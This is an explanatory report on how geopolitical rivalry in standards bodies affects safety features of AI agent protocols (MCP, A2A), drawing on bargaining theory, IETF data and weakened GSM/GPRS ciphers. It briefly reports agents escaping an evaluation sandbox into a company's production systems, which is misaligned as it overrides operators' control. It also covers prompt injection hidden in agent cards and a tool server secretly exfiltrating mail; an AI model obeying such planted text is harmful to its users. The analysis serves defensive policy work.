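# How geopolitical rivalry in standards bodies shapes the safety features of AI agent protocols

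## Agent protocols, their safety features and the bodies that set standards

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by calling tools, online services or other agents. An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for how agents find, identify and communicate with tools and each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. China has its own protocol family, the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP), which underlies a series of national guidance documents.

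Before such protocols, each pairing of an agent and a tool could need its own connecting code. With a common format, a tool maker writes one program and any compatible agent can use it, so every new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the rest. Adoption has been fast. MCP servers are the programs that offer tools to agents. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares agent protocols with those of the early internet, cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected machines.

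A protocol's rules also affect how much control people keep over agents. A safety feature is any part of a protocol that lets people limit, watch, trace or stop what an agent does, or that protects users from abuse. The main ones are agent identity, limited permissions, human approval, logging and revocation.

### One trip, two protocols

Suppose a traveller in San Francisco tells an assistant app to book a flight to New York next week for under $400, on a day without meetings. The assistant has to read the traveller's calendar and then find a ticket seller.

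The traveller's app connects to the calendar through MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the app itself, the server is a small program that provides access to the calendar, and the client is a connector inside the host, one for each server. The client first requests a list of tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and expected inputs. The language model picks a tool, the client sends a call with its name and the dates, and the server returns the week's meetings. The full conversation stays with the host, so the calendar server never receives the traveller's budget. The host also manages consent and permissions.

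The ticket is different because the seller, a travel agency, has its own agent, which runs on a model the assistant's maker knows nothing about. A2A is designed for cases where the other agent is opaque, meaning that the assistant cannot see its tools, memory or plan. Ghumare (2026) reduces the protocol to four objects in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that gives the agent's name, its abilities, where to reach it and how to log in. A message carries text or data. A task is a unit of work with an ID and a state that changes as the work proceeds. An artifact is what the task produces, here the ticket.

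The A2A specification includes a worked example similar to this errand. The client sends "Book me a flight". The remote agent opens a task, marks it as waiting for input and asks which two cities the flight is between. The client replies under the same task ID, and the work resumes. If the remote agent later needs someone to authorise a payment, it can move the task to a different waiting state, and the assistant can pass the request to the traveller. The agency's agent will probably call its own fare database and payment system over MCP, so a single booking can use both protocols several times.

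### Where the safety features come in

The assistant needs to verify the agency's identity before sending its first message, because it is about to hand over a passport number and its only information about the agency is the card. The second part of Ghumare's guide describes two attacks documented by the security firm Palo Alto Networks. In one, a forger copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so the passport number goes to the forger. In the other, the card's descriptive text contains hidden instructions for the model that reads it. A digital signature exposes the altered address, but it does little against the hidden instructions if the attacker is also the signer, and a valid signature is no evidence that the signer is honest. The agency also needs to verify whose assistant is calling, because otherwise a stranger could cancel the booking.

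Next the assistant has to give the agency's agent some authority, ideally to charge one card, once, for up to $400. Software usually carries authority in a token, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission, and tokens tend to be tied to an agent rather than to a particular job. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) argues against this practice. AGNTCY makes identity software for agents, so it has an alternative to offer. It argues that an agent with a broad token and a narrow job can log in correctly and still reach far more than it needs. Its example is an OpenAI evaluation in which agents told to solve a security benchmark broke out of their test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, looking for anything that would help. This example supports the argument less strongly than AGNTCY intends.

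The agents had exploited an unknown flaw in the software around them, and a permission rule cannot restrict an agent that has bypassed the program enforcing it. Narrowly scoped tokens would still have limited what the agents could do with any credentials they held.

Permissions are easier to enforce in some protocols than in others. An MCP call names the tool, so a rule can allow a fare search and block a purchase. An A2A message is mostly free text for another agent to interpret, so there is no tool name for a rule to match. AGNTCY proposes an add-on in which the caller declares the operation it wants. This declaration could only narrow the caller's rights.

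Without human approval, the traveller may not learn that an agent has bought a non-refundable ticket until the bank reports the charge. Both protocols provide a way to ask for approval. According to the release notes of Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool can return a question in the middle of a call, such as whether the price is acceptable, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. In A2A, a request from an agent several steps down can pass up the chain of waiting tasks until it reaches a person. To judge the request, that person needs to see both the original errand and the exact step awaiting consent. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), one engineer's post on the blog of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes core internet standards, works through a restaurant booking and raises the concern of prompt fatigue. People who are asked too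 often get into the habit of clicking "yes", so an approval screen can be switched on and still fail to protect them.

If the ticket is for the wrong week, the model may have misread the calendar, the agency's agent may have misread the message, or the fare tool may have returned bad data. Investigators need logs to find out which. Ghumare notes that each layer keeps its own records, so the record of a request that passes from one agent to another and then to a tool is split between them. A2A's task IDs help to join these records, and A2A guidance for companies recommends sending a common trace identifier with each request and keeping audit trails.

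Some of this recording can happen at an agent gateway, an intermediary where agents register and which can route, log and filter their messages. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a gateway can check it without opening the contents. An employer could use a gateway to stop its staff's AI agents from buying business-class seats, but a government with access to the same gateway could use it to learn who is flying where. Whether a logging feature protects people therefore depends a good deal on who holds the logs, which a standard's list of features does not determine.

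Revocation means withdrawing an authority after granting it. Once the trip is over, the agency's agent should no longer be able to charge the card. Revocation also matters when a trusted party turns bad. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that had built up trust over 15 versions before it began secretly copying users' mail to an outside machine. A check at installation would have found nothing wrong. Cancelling a task is weaker than revocation. A2A has a cancel request, but it may fail, and even a successful cancellation does not necessarily disable a token the agent already holds.

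### How a specification binds

Protocol specifications use a few capitalised words to show how binding each requirement is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), an IETF document, defines these words. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something an implementer may skip for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks a free choice. The choice of word can therefore affect how widely a defence is adopted. Under A2A, a server MUST authenticate every request, but an agent card MAY carry a signature, so each maker chooses whether to use this defence against forged cards.

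Nobody enforces a MUST in a voluntary specification. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, outside developers remain free to deviate, and they comply mainly because they want their software to work with everyone else's. This pressure is strongest where the other side can detect a breach. An agent that sends no valid credentials gets an error message, but an app that never shows its user a confirmation screen can send exactly the same messages as one that does, so the server can't detect the difference. Because missing human approval or logging is usually undetectable in this way, unlike a missing identity check, a MUST on approval or logging probably has to be backed by a law, a certificate or a large customer's purchasing rules.

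Standards can require makers to build in a safety feature without requiring operators to switch it on. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) records the IETF's consensus that its standard protocols must use strong security. Under its section titled "MUST is for Implementors", software makers must include the protection so that operators can turn it on when they need it, but operators may leave it off. The IETF published the specification for HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still served unencrypted pages by default. Certificates cost money and set-up was notoriously hard. HTTPS became widespread only after a free certificate service appeared, browsers began to warn about unencrypted pages and the US government required HTTPS on federal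 sites.

A safety feature can meet one of five fates on its way into a standard.

| Fate | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Binds everyone who follows the standard | Every agent must sign its card and refuse unsigned cards from others |
| Optional | The standard allows it but binds nobody to it | The standard has a price-confirmation message, and each airline chooses whether to send it |
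| Split | Different countries have different versions | One country accepts only identities from a state registry and another accepts any web domain, so some agents cannot prove who they are abroad |
| Weakened | Included at reduced strength | Every agent must sign its card, but with a key so short that a well-funded attacker can forge the signature |
| Left out | Absent from the standard | No message exists for withdrawing a permission, so the traveller has to wait for it to expire |

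The categories can overlap. The short signing key in the table is both compulsory and weak, which may be the worst case, since anyone checking the standard against a list would mark the feature as present. A feature that every maker must build is still optional in practice if any operator may turn it off. An optional feature differs from an omitted one because it has an agreed format, so two firms that want it can use it together, and a legislature can later make it compulsory without designing anything new.

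### Who votes

What happens to a safety feature depends partly on who has a say, and standards bodies differ widely in this. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Companies can pay to join its technical work, but only member states have a formal vote. Its recommendations are voluntary until a country writes them into law. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI, have one national member per country. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating national members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. A company that wants something from ISO must first persuade its own national committee.

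3GPP, the partnership that writes the 4G and 5G specifications for mobile networks, has a hybrid structure. Firms do most of the work, but they join through regional partners such as ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States and CCSA in China. Members seek consensus and, if they cannot reach it, hold a vote that needs 71 per cent to pass. Governments do not run the meetings, but they can pressure the companies that attend.

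The IETF has no members or national delegations. Anyone may join a working group, and its chairs judge when it has reached "rough consensus", often by having the room hum. Each year, ten randomly chosen contributors select people for the leadership posts. This openness has limits in practice. Large companies pay engineers to take part full-time, and Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of draft documents from 2010 to 2019.

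Members of a consortium usually pay for influence. The Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, sells membership of its consortia in tiers. At one of them, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, each platinum member appoints a representative to the governing board. Gold members share one seat for every five firms and silver members one for every ten, up to three seats for each of these two tiers. The board handles money and strategy, while the programmers who maintain each project generally make the technical decisions. Many of these programmers work for the member firms.

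The American and Chinese national bodies have different roles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes guidance and supports standards that industry writes. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) oversees a state system of national standards, which can be mandatory, recommended or, if they have the prefix GB/Z, for guidance only. SAC also represents China in ISO, while a private body, the American National Standards Institute, represents the United States.

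The effect of a vote in any of these bodies depends on how widely the resulting standard is adopted. In the 1980s, ISO and the ITU's predecessor committee developed a full set of network standards, Open Systems Interconnection, with the backing of the European Community and vendors such as IBM. The rival internet protocols came from a smaller community that insisted on working software. Bucknall and colleagues report that by the early 1990s many of the ISO committees were coordinating their work by email over the protocols they meant to replace. Similarly, a government could win an ITU vote on agent safety but change little about how agents behave if developers have already adopted something else.

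### A national contest

That prospect of developers settling early helps explain why agent standards became a national matter in 2026. MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation consortium whose eight top-tier members are all American companies. Whoever maintains a widely used specification has power over its users that no government granted. NIST's February 2026 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* combines the goal of trustworthy agents with that of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". China's guidance series on agent interconnection is also dated 2026.

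When rival states compete over these standards, do identity, limited permission, human approval, logging and revocation end up required, optional, split, weakened or left out? How much of the result is due to the rivalry? Bucknall and colleagues set geopolitics aside and find that costs, old software and commercial incentives are enough to explain why security tends to be added late. An optional signature on an agent card is therefore not evidence of national rivalry. Better evidence would be a feature whose status changed when a government took an interest in it, or one that differed between two standards bodies facing similar costs but different national pressures.

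## Bargaining theory and data on standards committees

Bargaining theory helps narrow the search for such a feature. It gives reasons to expect national rivalry to endanger some safety features but not others, and it suggests what a committee does when neither side will give way. Most of the theory comes from older disputes over radio, telephones and modems.

### What states quarrel over

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, examined why states had common rules for some kinds of communication and not for others. Krasner argued that states generally preferred any of several common rules to none, but fought over which one to have. Communications therefore did not fit the familiar market-failure explanation of international rules, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party's self-interest gets in the way. In Krasner's cases, relative power decided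 where states ended up on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no party can do better without another doing worse.

States formed no common regime for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth by satellite, where power was unevenly distributed and they disagreed on basic principles. They did form regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could get its way alone, and they changed the rules as the balance of power shifted. Agent protocols look closer to telecommunications, because an American assistant cannot book a seat through a Chinese airline's agent unless the two exchange compatible messages, however powerful either government is.

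The political scientist Daniel Drezner developed a typology of such bargains in his book *All Politics Is Global*. His great powers are jurisdictions with very large home markets. Multinational companies prefer to make one product for everyone, so they tend to follow the rules of their largest customers. The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs Internet governance* (2007) criticizes the book but calls the typology useful and explains which pattern of interests leads to each of its four outcomes. The last column of the table applies them to agents.

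| Outcome | Great powers | Other states | An identity rule for agents might become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Agree | Mostly go along | One rule that nearly everyone applies |
| Club standard | Agree | Resist | A rule that the great powers adopt in a smaller body and then press on others |
| Rival standards | Disagree | Line up in camps | Two identity systems, each with its own allies |
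| Sham standard | Disagree | Scatter | A global declaration that agents should be identifiable, which nobody enforces |

The great powers in the original version were the United States and the European Union. China's market now gives it the same weight, so a harmonised standard needs one more government's agreement.

Sham standards are easiest to maintain for features whose absence outsiders cannot detect, such as logging and human approval. Governments that disagree about logging could all sign a rule on it without changing what they do, but outsiders would soon notice if anyone ignored a global identity rule.

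### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are made up for illustration. Two blocs, A and B, each have an agent protocol. If both adopt B's protocol, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If both adopt A's, A gets 3 and B gets 2. If each keeps its own, both get 1, because their agents can no longer deal with each other. Each bloc prefers its own protocol but would rather adopt the other's than have no shared protocol. Suppose B has the stronger bargaining position, so its protocol is the one under negotiation.

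Adding signed agent cards to the model raises every payoff by 0.5 if protection against forged cards is worth 0.5 to each bloc under any arrangement. Both blocs still prefer a common protocol, and neither could gain by removing the signatures, so they keep the feature despite their disagreement. Even governments that resent each other's gains would probably keep it, because it doesn't change the gap between their payoffs.

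Suppose B also wants every agent to enrol in a registry that B's government runs. B's officials could then see which agents exist and remove any they distrust, which is worth r to B. A would lose 1.5 because its agents would depend on those officials. If the blocs split, B can keep the registry at home, and A loses nothing from it.

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt B's protocol, without the registry | 2 | 3 |
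| Both adopt B's protocol, with the registry | 0.5 | 3 + r |
| Each keeps its own protocol, and B has the registry at home | 1 | 1 + r |

A refuses the registry because a common protocol that includes it is worth 0.5 to A, less than the 1 it would get from a split. B then chooses between a common protocol without the registry, worth 3, and a split with it, worth 1 + r. If r is below 2, B drops the registry to get the deal. If r is above 2, B prefers the split, and only B's protocol has the registry. In both cases, A's objection has nothing to do with whether the registry would catch dangerous agents.

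These results assume that B must offer the whole registry or nothing. Suppose a half-strength version, perhaps one that lists agents but cannot remove them, is worth half as much to B and burdens A half as much. A would accept it, since 1.25 is more than 1, and B would prefer it to a split for any r below 4. The committee would then produce a weakened feature.

The result also depends on how bad a split would be. Drezner's example is the electrical socket. Travellers would benefit from a single world design, but rewiring a country costs far more than buying adapters, so governments have no reason to agree on one. Gateways that translate between protocols can serve as adapters for agents. Better gateways would make a split less harmful but also more likely. If they raised the payoff from a split from 1 to 1.8, A would reject any feature that lowered its payoff by more than 0.2, and B would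 walk away over any registry worth more than 1.2.

The features at risk are therefore those that shift control from one side to the other. An approval prompt involves only a traveller and their own app, so it gives neither government much power over the other. Nor does a token that can charge one card once. Identity, logging and revocation can shift control to whoever issues the identities, holds the logs or controls revocation. Designers can sometimes choose a version that shifts less control. For example, a signature tied to a web domain gives any one government less power than enrolment in a state registry does, although Chinese officials may not regard the domain-name system as neutral either, because of its American origins.

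### Holding out

The split in the example would disappear if B could pay A. A payment of 1.5 would leave A as well off as it would be without the registry, and B would still have 1.5 + r, more than the 1 + r it gets from a split.

Standards bodies discourage such payments. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) explain that payments between competitors could break antitrust law, and that firms might submit weak proposals in order to be paid to withdraw them. Trading favours between committees is also difficult, because a promise to return a favour later is hard to enforce. If members cannot find a technical compromise either, each side argues for its own proposal, or waits, until the other gives up. Economists call this a war of attrition.

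In Farrell and Simcoe's model there are two sponsors, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. When the committee adopts a proposal of quality q, its sponsor receives W × q and the other sponsor receives L × q, with W larger than L. The relative gap, v = (W − L)/L, measures the sponsors' vested interest. At every moment each sponsor weighs the cost of waiting a little longer, with no standard and no income from one, against the chance that its rival is about to concede. Winning is worth more to a sponsor with a better proposal, so that sponsor holds out longer. The time at which a sponsor gives up is

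t(q) = (v / r) × ln(μ / K(q))

Here r is the rate at which sponsors discount the future (above, it was the registry's value), μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than q. The better proposal always wins in this equilibrium, and the delay grows in proportion to v.

With one of the simplest quality distributions that fits the paper's examples and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the sponsor of a proposal twice as good as the worst possible one holds out for about three and a half years if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as losing. If winning is worth 2.5 times as much, the sponsor holds out for more than ten years. With that distribution, once winning is worth more than twice as much as losing, tossing a coin at the start is better for the sponsors on average than waiting.

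Real committees can be nearly as slow. The IEC reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991. An IEEE committee on ultra-wideband wireless disbanded after three years because its rival factions, each with its own consortium, could not agree.

The one benefit of waiting in the model is that it selects the better proposal. This assumes that only quality makes a sponsor patient. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that large firms may be in less of a hurry for a standard than small ones, in which case waiting favours large firms. A government with a huge home market and money for subsidies can also hold out, whatever the quality of its protocol. National rivalry could therefore lengthen the delay and remove its benefit.

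Disputes also delay features that nobody opposes. If signed cards and a registry are in the same draft, the signed cards are held up until the argument about the registry ends, and makers meanwhile ship agents without them.

Farrell and Simcoe suggest letting a neutral participant break the deadlock after a while. This could be a government with a deadline, a bloc of disinterested voters or a very large customer. It is hard to say who would fill that role between Washington and Beijing. They also suggest starting before firms have much to lose. They compare a late start to leaving for work just before rush hour, when each minute's delay adds more than a minute to the journey. Developers took up MCP so quickly that firms may already have much to lose.

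### Putting both options in the standard

Committees can also avoid choosing between competing proposals by including more than one in the standard. Farrell and Simcoe write that the committee for X.25, an early standard for sending data in packets, included incompatible options to satisfy members who already had systems in service. Negotiators on V.42, a modem standard, broke a deadlock by including both competing protocols.

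In the worked example, if the registry is optional and B gets its full value by using it at home, A gets 2 and B gets 3 + r. Both do at least as well as under any other arrangement that A would accept. For a feature that shifts control, optional status is probably the most likely outcome whenever the text allows it.

But two products can conform to a standard with many options and still fail to work together. If B's agents refuse to talk to unregistered agents from A, A's companies must register their agents after all or lose the business. The blocs would then be split even though they officially share a standard. Even so, a standard with options is better than none, because it settles the uncontroversial parts and makes converters between the rest cheaper to build.

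Farrell and Simcoe reason that vendors will favour quick, incomplete standards with too many options if users pay for most of the converters between incompatible products while vendors share the cost of delay. Vendors seem to have a similar incentive on safety. An agent maker loses sales while a committee argues over whether to require human approval, but the traveller pays if the agent buys an unwanted ticket.

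### Choosing the committee

A sponsor can often take its proposal to another standards body, an option the discussion so far has left out. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes this choice in three steps. A sponsor picks a body to certify its technology, the body approves or rejects it and may demand changes, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A strict body is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users. Sponsors of attractive technologies can therefore go to a friendly body and concede little, while sponsors of weaker ones need a stricter body's endorsement.

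Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, compared this model with the written procedures of actual bodies. As the model predicts, bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and better standards tended to go to friendlier bodies. The concessions they studied were matters such as royalty-free licensing, so applying the findings to safety is an extrapolation. If the pattern does extend to safety, a protocol that developers already want faces little pressure to accept a burdensome safety requirement, while a new protocol may have to concede more.

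Governments have a further reason to shop around because voting rules differ so much between standards bodies. A state that can gather votes will prefer the ITU, and one whose companies dominate a consortium will prefer the consortium. When Huawei promoted a redesigned internet protocol, "New IP", at the ITU, it drew objections partly because internet protocols had been the IETF's responsibility. Forum shopping shortens some wars of attrition because the two sides no longer have to agree on one standard. Each side backs its own instead, as in the national contests over Wi-Fi security.

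### Delay at the IETF

The best data on conflict in a standards body come from the IETF. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, the manuscript of a 2012 journal article) tests whether committees slow down when their members have more to win or lose. The sample is 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. In those years the internet changed from a research network into a business. Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of .com and .net addresses among the organisations on each working group's mailing list, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

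A simple comparison of commercial and academic working groups would mislead if commercially important standards were also technically harder. Simcoe therefore compared standards, which carry the IETF's endorsement, with the informational and experimental papers that the same groups publish. Those papers go through the same review but give participants less reason to fight. If business participation slows the standards but not the other papers, conflict is a more likely cause than complexity.

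Simcoe found this pattern. In the main estimate, which uses 1,166 published documents, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other papers. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies almost eight extra months. The average standard took 774 days. The estimate falls to 5.4 days per point when documents are compared only within single working groups, and rises to 12.3 when Simcoe corrects for drafts that change document type during review. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

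The delays were worst for protocols close to the user. Estimates for the IETF's six technical areas ranged from about −1 to nearly 12 days per point, with the highest in the areas that handle applications and transport, the layer beneath them. New products were appearing at those layers, while engineers had settled the lower ones before businesses got involved. Agent protocols also sit near the top, so the higher estimates are probably the better guide.

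Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, although this effect is weaker within single working groups. Simcoe attributes the delay to the fact that these authors usually work on only one or two standards and have few things to trade, such as a patent licence or support in another committee. Someone who joins a committee only to argue for user safety is in much the same position.

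In Simcoe's model, conflict can delay a standard but also improve it, because members of a divided committee hold out for a higher-quality proposal before they settle. This benefit may disappear if they reach agreement by adding everyone's demands to the design. Simcoe did not measure the effect on particular features, and the data cover conflict between companies, not states.

The IETF's archive could still support a more direct test. Simcoe counted words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY in each draft, but used the counts mainly to judge whether its authors intended it to become a standard. Comparing the first and final versions of each draft would show whether contested groups tend to change MUST to MAY. Sorting the groups by their participants' nationality would make the test more relevant to geopolitical rivalry.

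### Who holds the chairs

American officials have worried more about who runs the meetings than about delay. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that employees of Huawei and China Mobile held key posts on 5G bodies at the ITU and 3GPP. He warned that they might be able to steer those bodies towards standards favouring their own companies.

China's growing role in standards committees looks more or less alarming depending on the body and the starting date. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found that China's leadership positions in the technical committees of ISO and the IEC had multiplied between five and 17 times over a few decades, while the American share had levelled off or fallen. Baron and Kanevskaia (2023), in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, cite a rise of nearly 70 per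 cent over ten years in the number of ISO and IEC secretariats held by China, but add that its total number of leadership posts seems to have grown little or even declined recently. These findings are compatible if China started from almost nothing and made most of its gains early.

Baron and Kanevskaia found that Chinese attendance had grown at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE group that writes Wi-Fi standards, but that Westerners were still a clear majority. The Chinese share of working-group chairs was smaller than that of attendees. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) also describes Chinese representation in standards bodies as far from disproportionate.

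Huawei was the first company to become the largest employer of attendees at all three bodies. Like other large companies, it holds more chairs than its attendance alone would predict. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm hold many of the chairs at 3GPP, and Cisco has long been a leading presence at the IETF.

Chairs have some power. They judge consensus, as at the IETF, and in some bodies they can also decide whether to call a vote. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) concedes that chairs shape the agenda and the order of speakers, but argues that counting chair positions is the wrong way to measure influence.

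In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) examined whether people become chairs because of their own qualifications or because of their employer, using 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people at 3GPP and the IETF. Experience and expertise mattered most at both. Working for a leading company also improved a person's chances at the IETF, where people formally attend as individuals, but not at 3GPP, where they openly represent member firms. Qualcomm and Intel, which have interests in both bodies, helped fund the research centre behind the study. If the result is right, moving an agent protocol to the IETF would not by itself free it from corporate influence, and a state that works through its companies could also benefit from that influence.

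None of these studies records what chairs did about a safety feature. A Huawei engineer would count the same whether they used the chair to strengthen encryption or weaken it. Nationality also reveals little about motive, since a company that sells worldwide may want things its government does not.

### The Entity List

The US government also changed the conditions under which companies could take part. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending controlled American technology to listed organisations without a licence. Explaining a design to a committee may count as sending technology to everyone present. RCR Wireless' *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (2019) reported that, within weeks, some consortia had suspended Huawei and others had restricted it to non-technical activities.

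In August the department published a two-page opinion that was supposed to clear up the confusion. According to Lawfare's *Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei*, the opinion declared various standards activities unlawful without authorisation but gave standards bodies little help in deciding how to treat Huawei as a member.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), which manages the list for the U.S. Commerce Department, noted that Huawei and 114 listed affiliates were still taking part in many important standards bodies. In June 2020 the department allowed American companies to share technology with Huawei for standards work if the technology had needed no licence before the listing. It said it wanted to ensure that the listing did not prevent American companies from contributing to standards.

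That exemption applied only to Huawei and its affiliates. Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021) reported trade groups' complaints that the presence of other listed Chinese companies still kept American firms out of important bodies. In September 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the exemption to everyone on the list and defined it by type of activity instead of type of organisation. A later rule loosened the controls again.

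The restrictions seem to have reduced American companies' own access, while Huawei went on to lead the attendance figures. But the evidence for reduced access is thin and comes mostly from companies and trade groups that wanted looser rules, and from officials explaining why they had loosened them. None of them says how many meetings American firms missed.

*Who steps into the void?*, a seminar paper on the same episode, has better data on a narrower point. It follows the proposals of 67 third-party companies through 535 3GPP meetings during the US sanctions on Huawei. Companies gained influence if they were technically able to replace one of the two sides or could pass information between them. Some of the influence that rivals lose by cutting ties may therefore go to companies in neither camp.

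The controls also directly affected safety technology. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* explains that the 2022 rule removed the licence requirement for releasing certain cryptographic technologies and software in standards work. Signed agent cards and secure tokens both depend on cryptography. Before the rule, an engineer who was unsure of the law could avoid legal risk by not discussing encryption when a listed company was present. Attendance figures cannot show whether anyone did this or whether it weakened a standard. Finding out would require the committees' drafts and minutes.

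## Telecom cases where states weakened encryption or required access

Phone and police-radio standards provide some of the evidence that attendance figures don't. Engineers have described what governments asked for in the committees, and researchers have analyzed the finished ciphers and measured their strength.

A cipher scrambles messages with a key, a secret number that sender and receiver share. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so every bit lost halves the number of guesses an eavesdropper has to make. A cipher's effective key length is the number of guesses an attacker needs, expressed in bits, and it can be much shorter than the actual key. A phone connects just as well with a weak cipher as with a strong one, so its owner has no easy way to notice a weak one.

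### GSM phones

European engineers negotiated GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, in the 1980s. Four of them later told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten that political pressure had weakened its encryption (Færaas, 2014, *We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's*). They had wanted a 128-bit key. According to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014), British negotiators asked for 48 bits, and one British delegate told Thomas Haug, a main architect of GSM, that the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. West Germany objected because it wanted protection from East German spies.

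Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* explains the compromise. The cipher, A5/1, had a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero, which left 54 effective bits. An eavesdropper had to try 64 times as many keys as under Britain's proposal, but about a thousand times fewer than with a full 64-bit key. The committee weakened the feature to avoid a split, as in the bargaining example with the half-strength registry.

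This account rests on memories some 25 years old. A standards paper from 2000 in the 3GPP archive attributes the short key to export restrictions, which barred stronger ciphers when engineers developed A5/1. Both explanations could be right, since a government that wants to listen to foreigners has a motive to restrict exports.

Outsiders soon learned that the cipher was weak. In 1994 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson posted source code for it on an internet newsgroup. In *A5*, Anderson (1994) put the effective key length at 40 bits at most, which is lower than the ten zeroed key bits alone would explain. He also mocked officials for treating the cipher as too weak to disclose when a year earlier they had considered it too good for Saddam Hussein.

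After cryptographers published new attacks, the 3GPP paper proposed a replacement, A5/3, with a full 64 effective bits, and a study of whether 128 was possible. Operators were slow to adopt it. The security researcher Karsten Nohl later published a code book for breaking A5/1, and ITPro's *GSM encryption key revealed* reported that the 21-year-old cipher still protected calls on 80 per cent of the world's mobile phones.

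GSM also had a weaker cipher for export, A5/2. Cryptographers broke it in 1999, and the industry removed it from new phones in the mid-2000s. A commenter who signed as "GSM Security Insider" under Schneier's *The Withdrawal of the A5/2 Encryption Algorithm* explained why removal was difficult. Phones could use the same key with both ciphers, so an attacker who got a phone to use A5/2 could recover the key and then read its A5/1 traffic too. The export cipher therefore endangered customers who were supposed to have the stronger A5/1, and the only effective fix was to remove A5/2 from phones. But far more networks used A5/2 than had to, and a phone without it could not roam on those networks, which would have cost operators money. The commenter is anonymous, but this incentive is plausible.

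### GPRS mobile data

GEA-1 was the first cipher for GPRS, which brought the internet to GSM phones. A group of experts at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, designed it in 1998. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, quote the design report, which called for a 64-bit key and an algorithm that was "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". The report did not specify how strong an exportable cipher could be. Six organisations spent 429 person-days on the work, and the evaluators judged the protection adequate.

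Beierle and colleagues obtained the secret design of GEA-1 from an anonymous source and found that it offered about 40 bits of strength. GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers, which are rows of 31, 32 and 33 bits, and then combines their contents to scramble the data. The shortest and longest registers together hold 64 bits, so they should have close to 2⁶⁴ possible joint starting positions, but they have only 2⁴⁰. They are like two dials on a combination lock that are geared together, so that each dial can show every number but most pairs of numbers never occur. An attacker can try all the pairs that do occur and look up the remaining register in a prepared table. This took 25 minutes on a cluster of four server processors.

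The weakness in GEA-1 depends on how the designers wired two of its registers. To test whether it could be accidental, the researchers generated a million random wirings for two registers of the same lengths. In 99.8 per cent of them the pair lost fewer than five bits of strength, and the worst lost nine, whereas the pair in GEA-1 loses 24. In the sample, wirings became about four times rarer with each further bit lost. If that trend continued, a loss of 24 bits would turn up about once in 200 trillion tries. Random wiring would almost certainly have avoided the problem, so somebody probably chose the weakness deliberately. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also presume that the designers hid it on purpose.

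The link to export rules is less direct. A French decree of 1998 removed the authorisation requirement for using or importing encryption that an attacker could break with 2⁴⁰ guesses. That limit matches the strength of the design, but the exemption did not cover exports, and another exemption in the same decree already covered civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption, however strong their encryption was. The match therefore suggests that officials tolerated 40-bit encryption, but it does not show that this decree determined the design.

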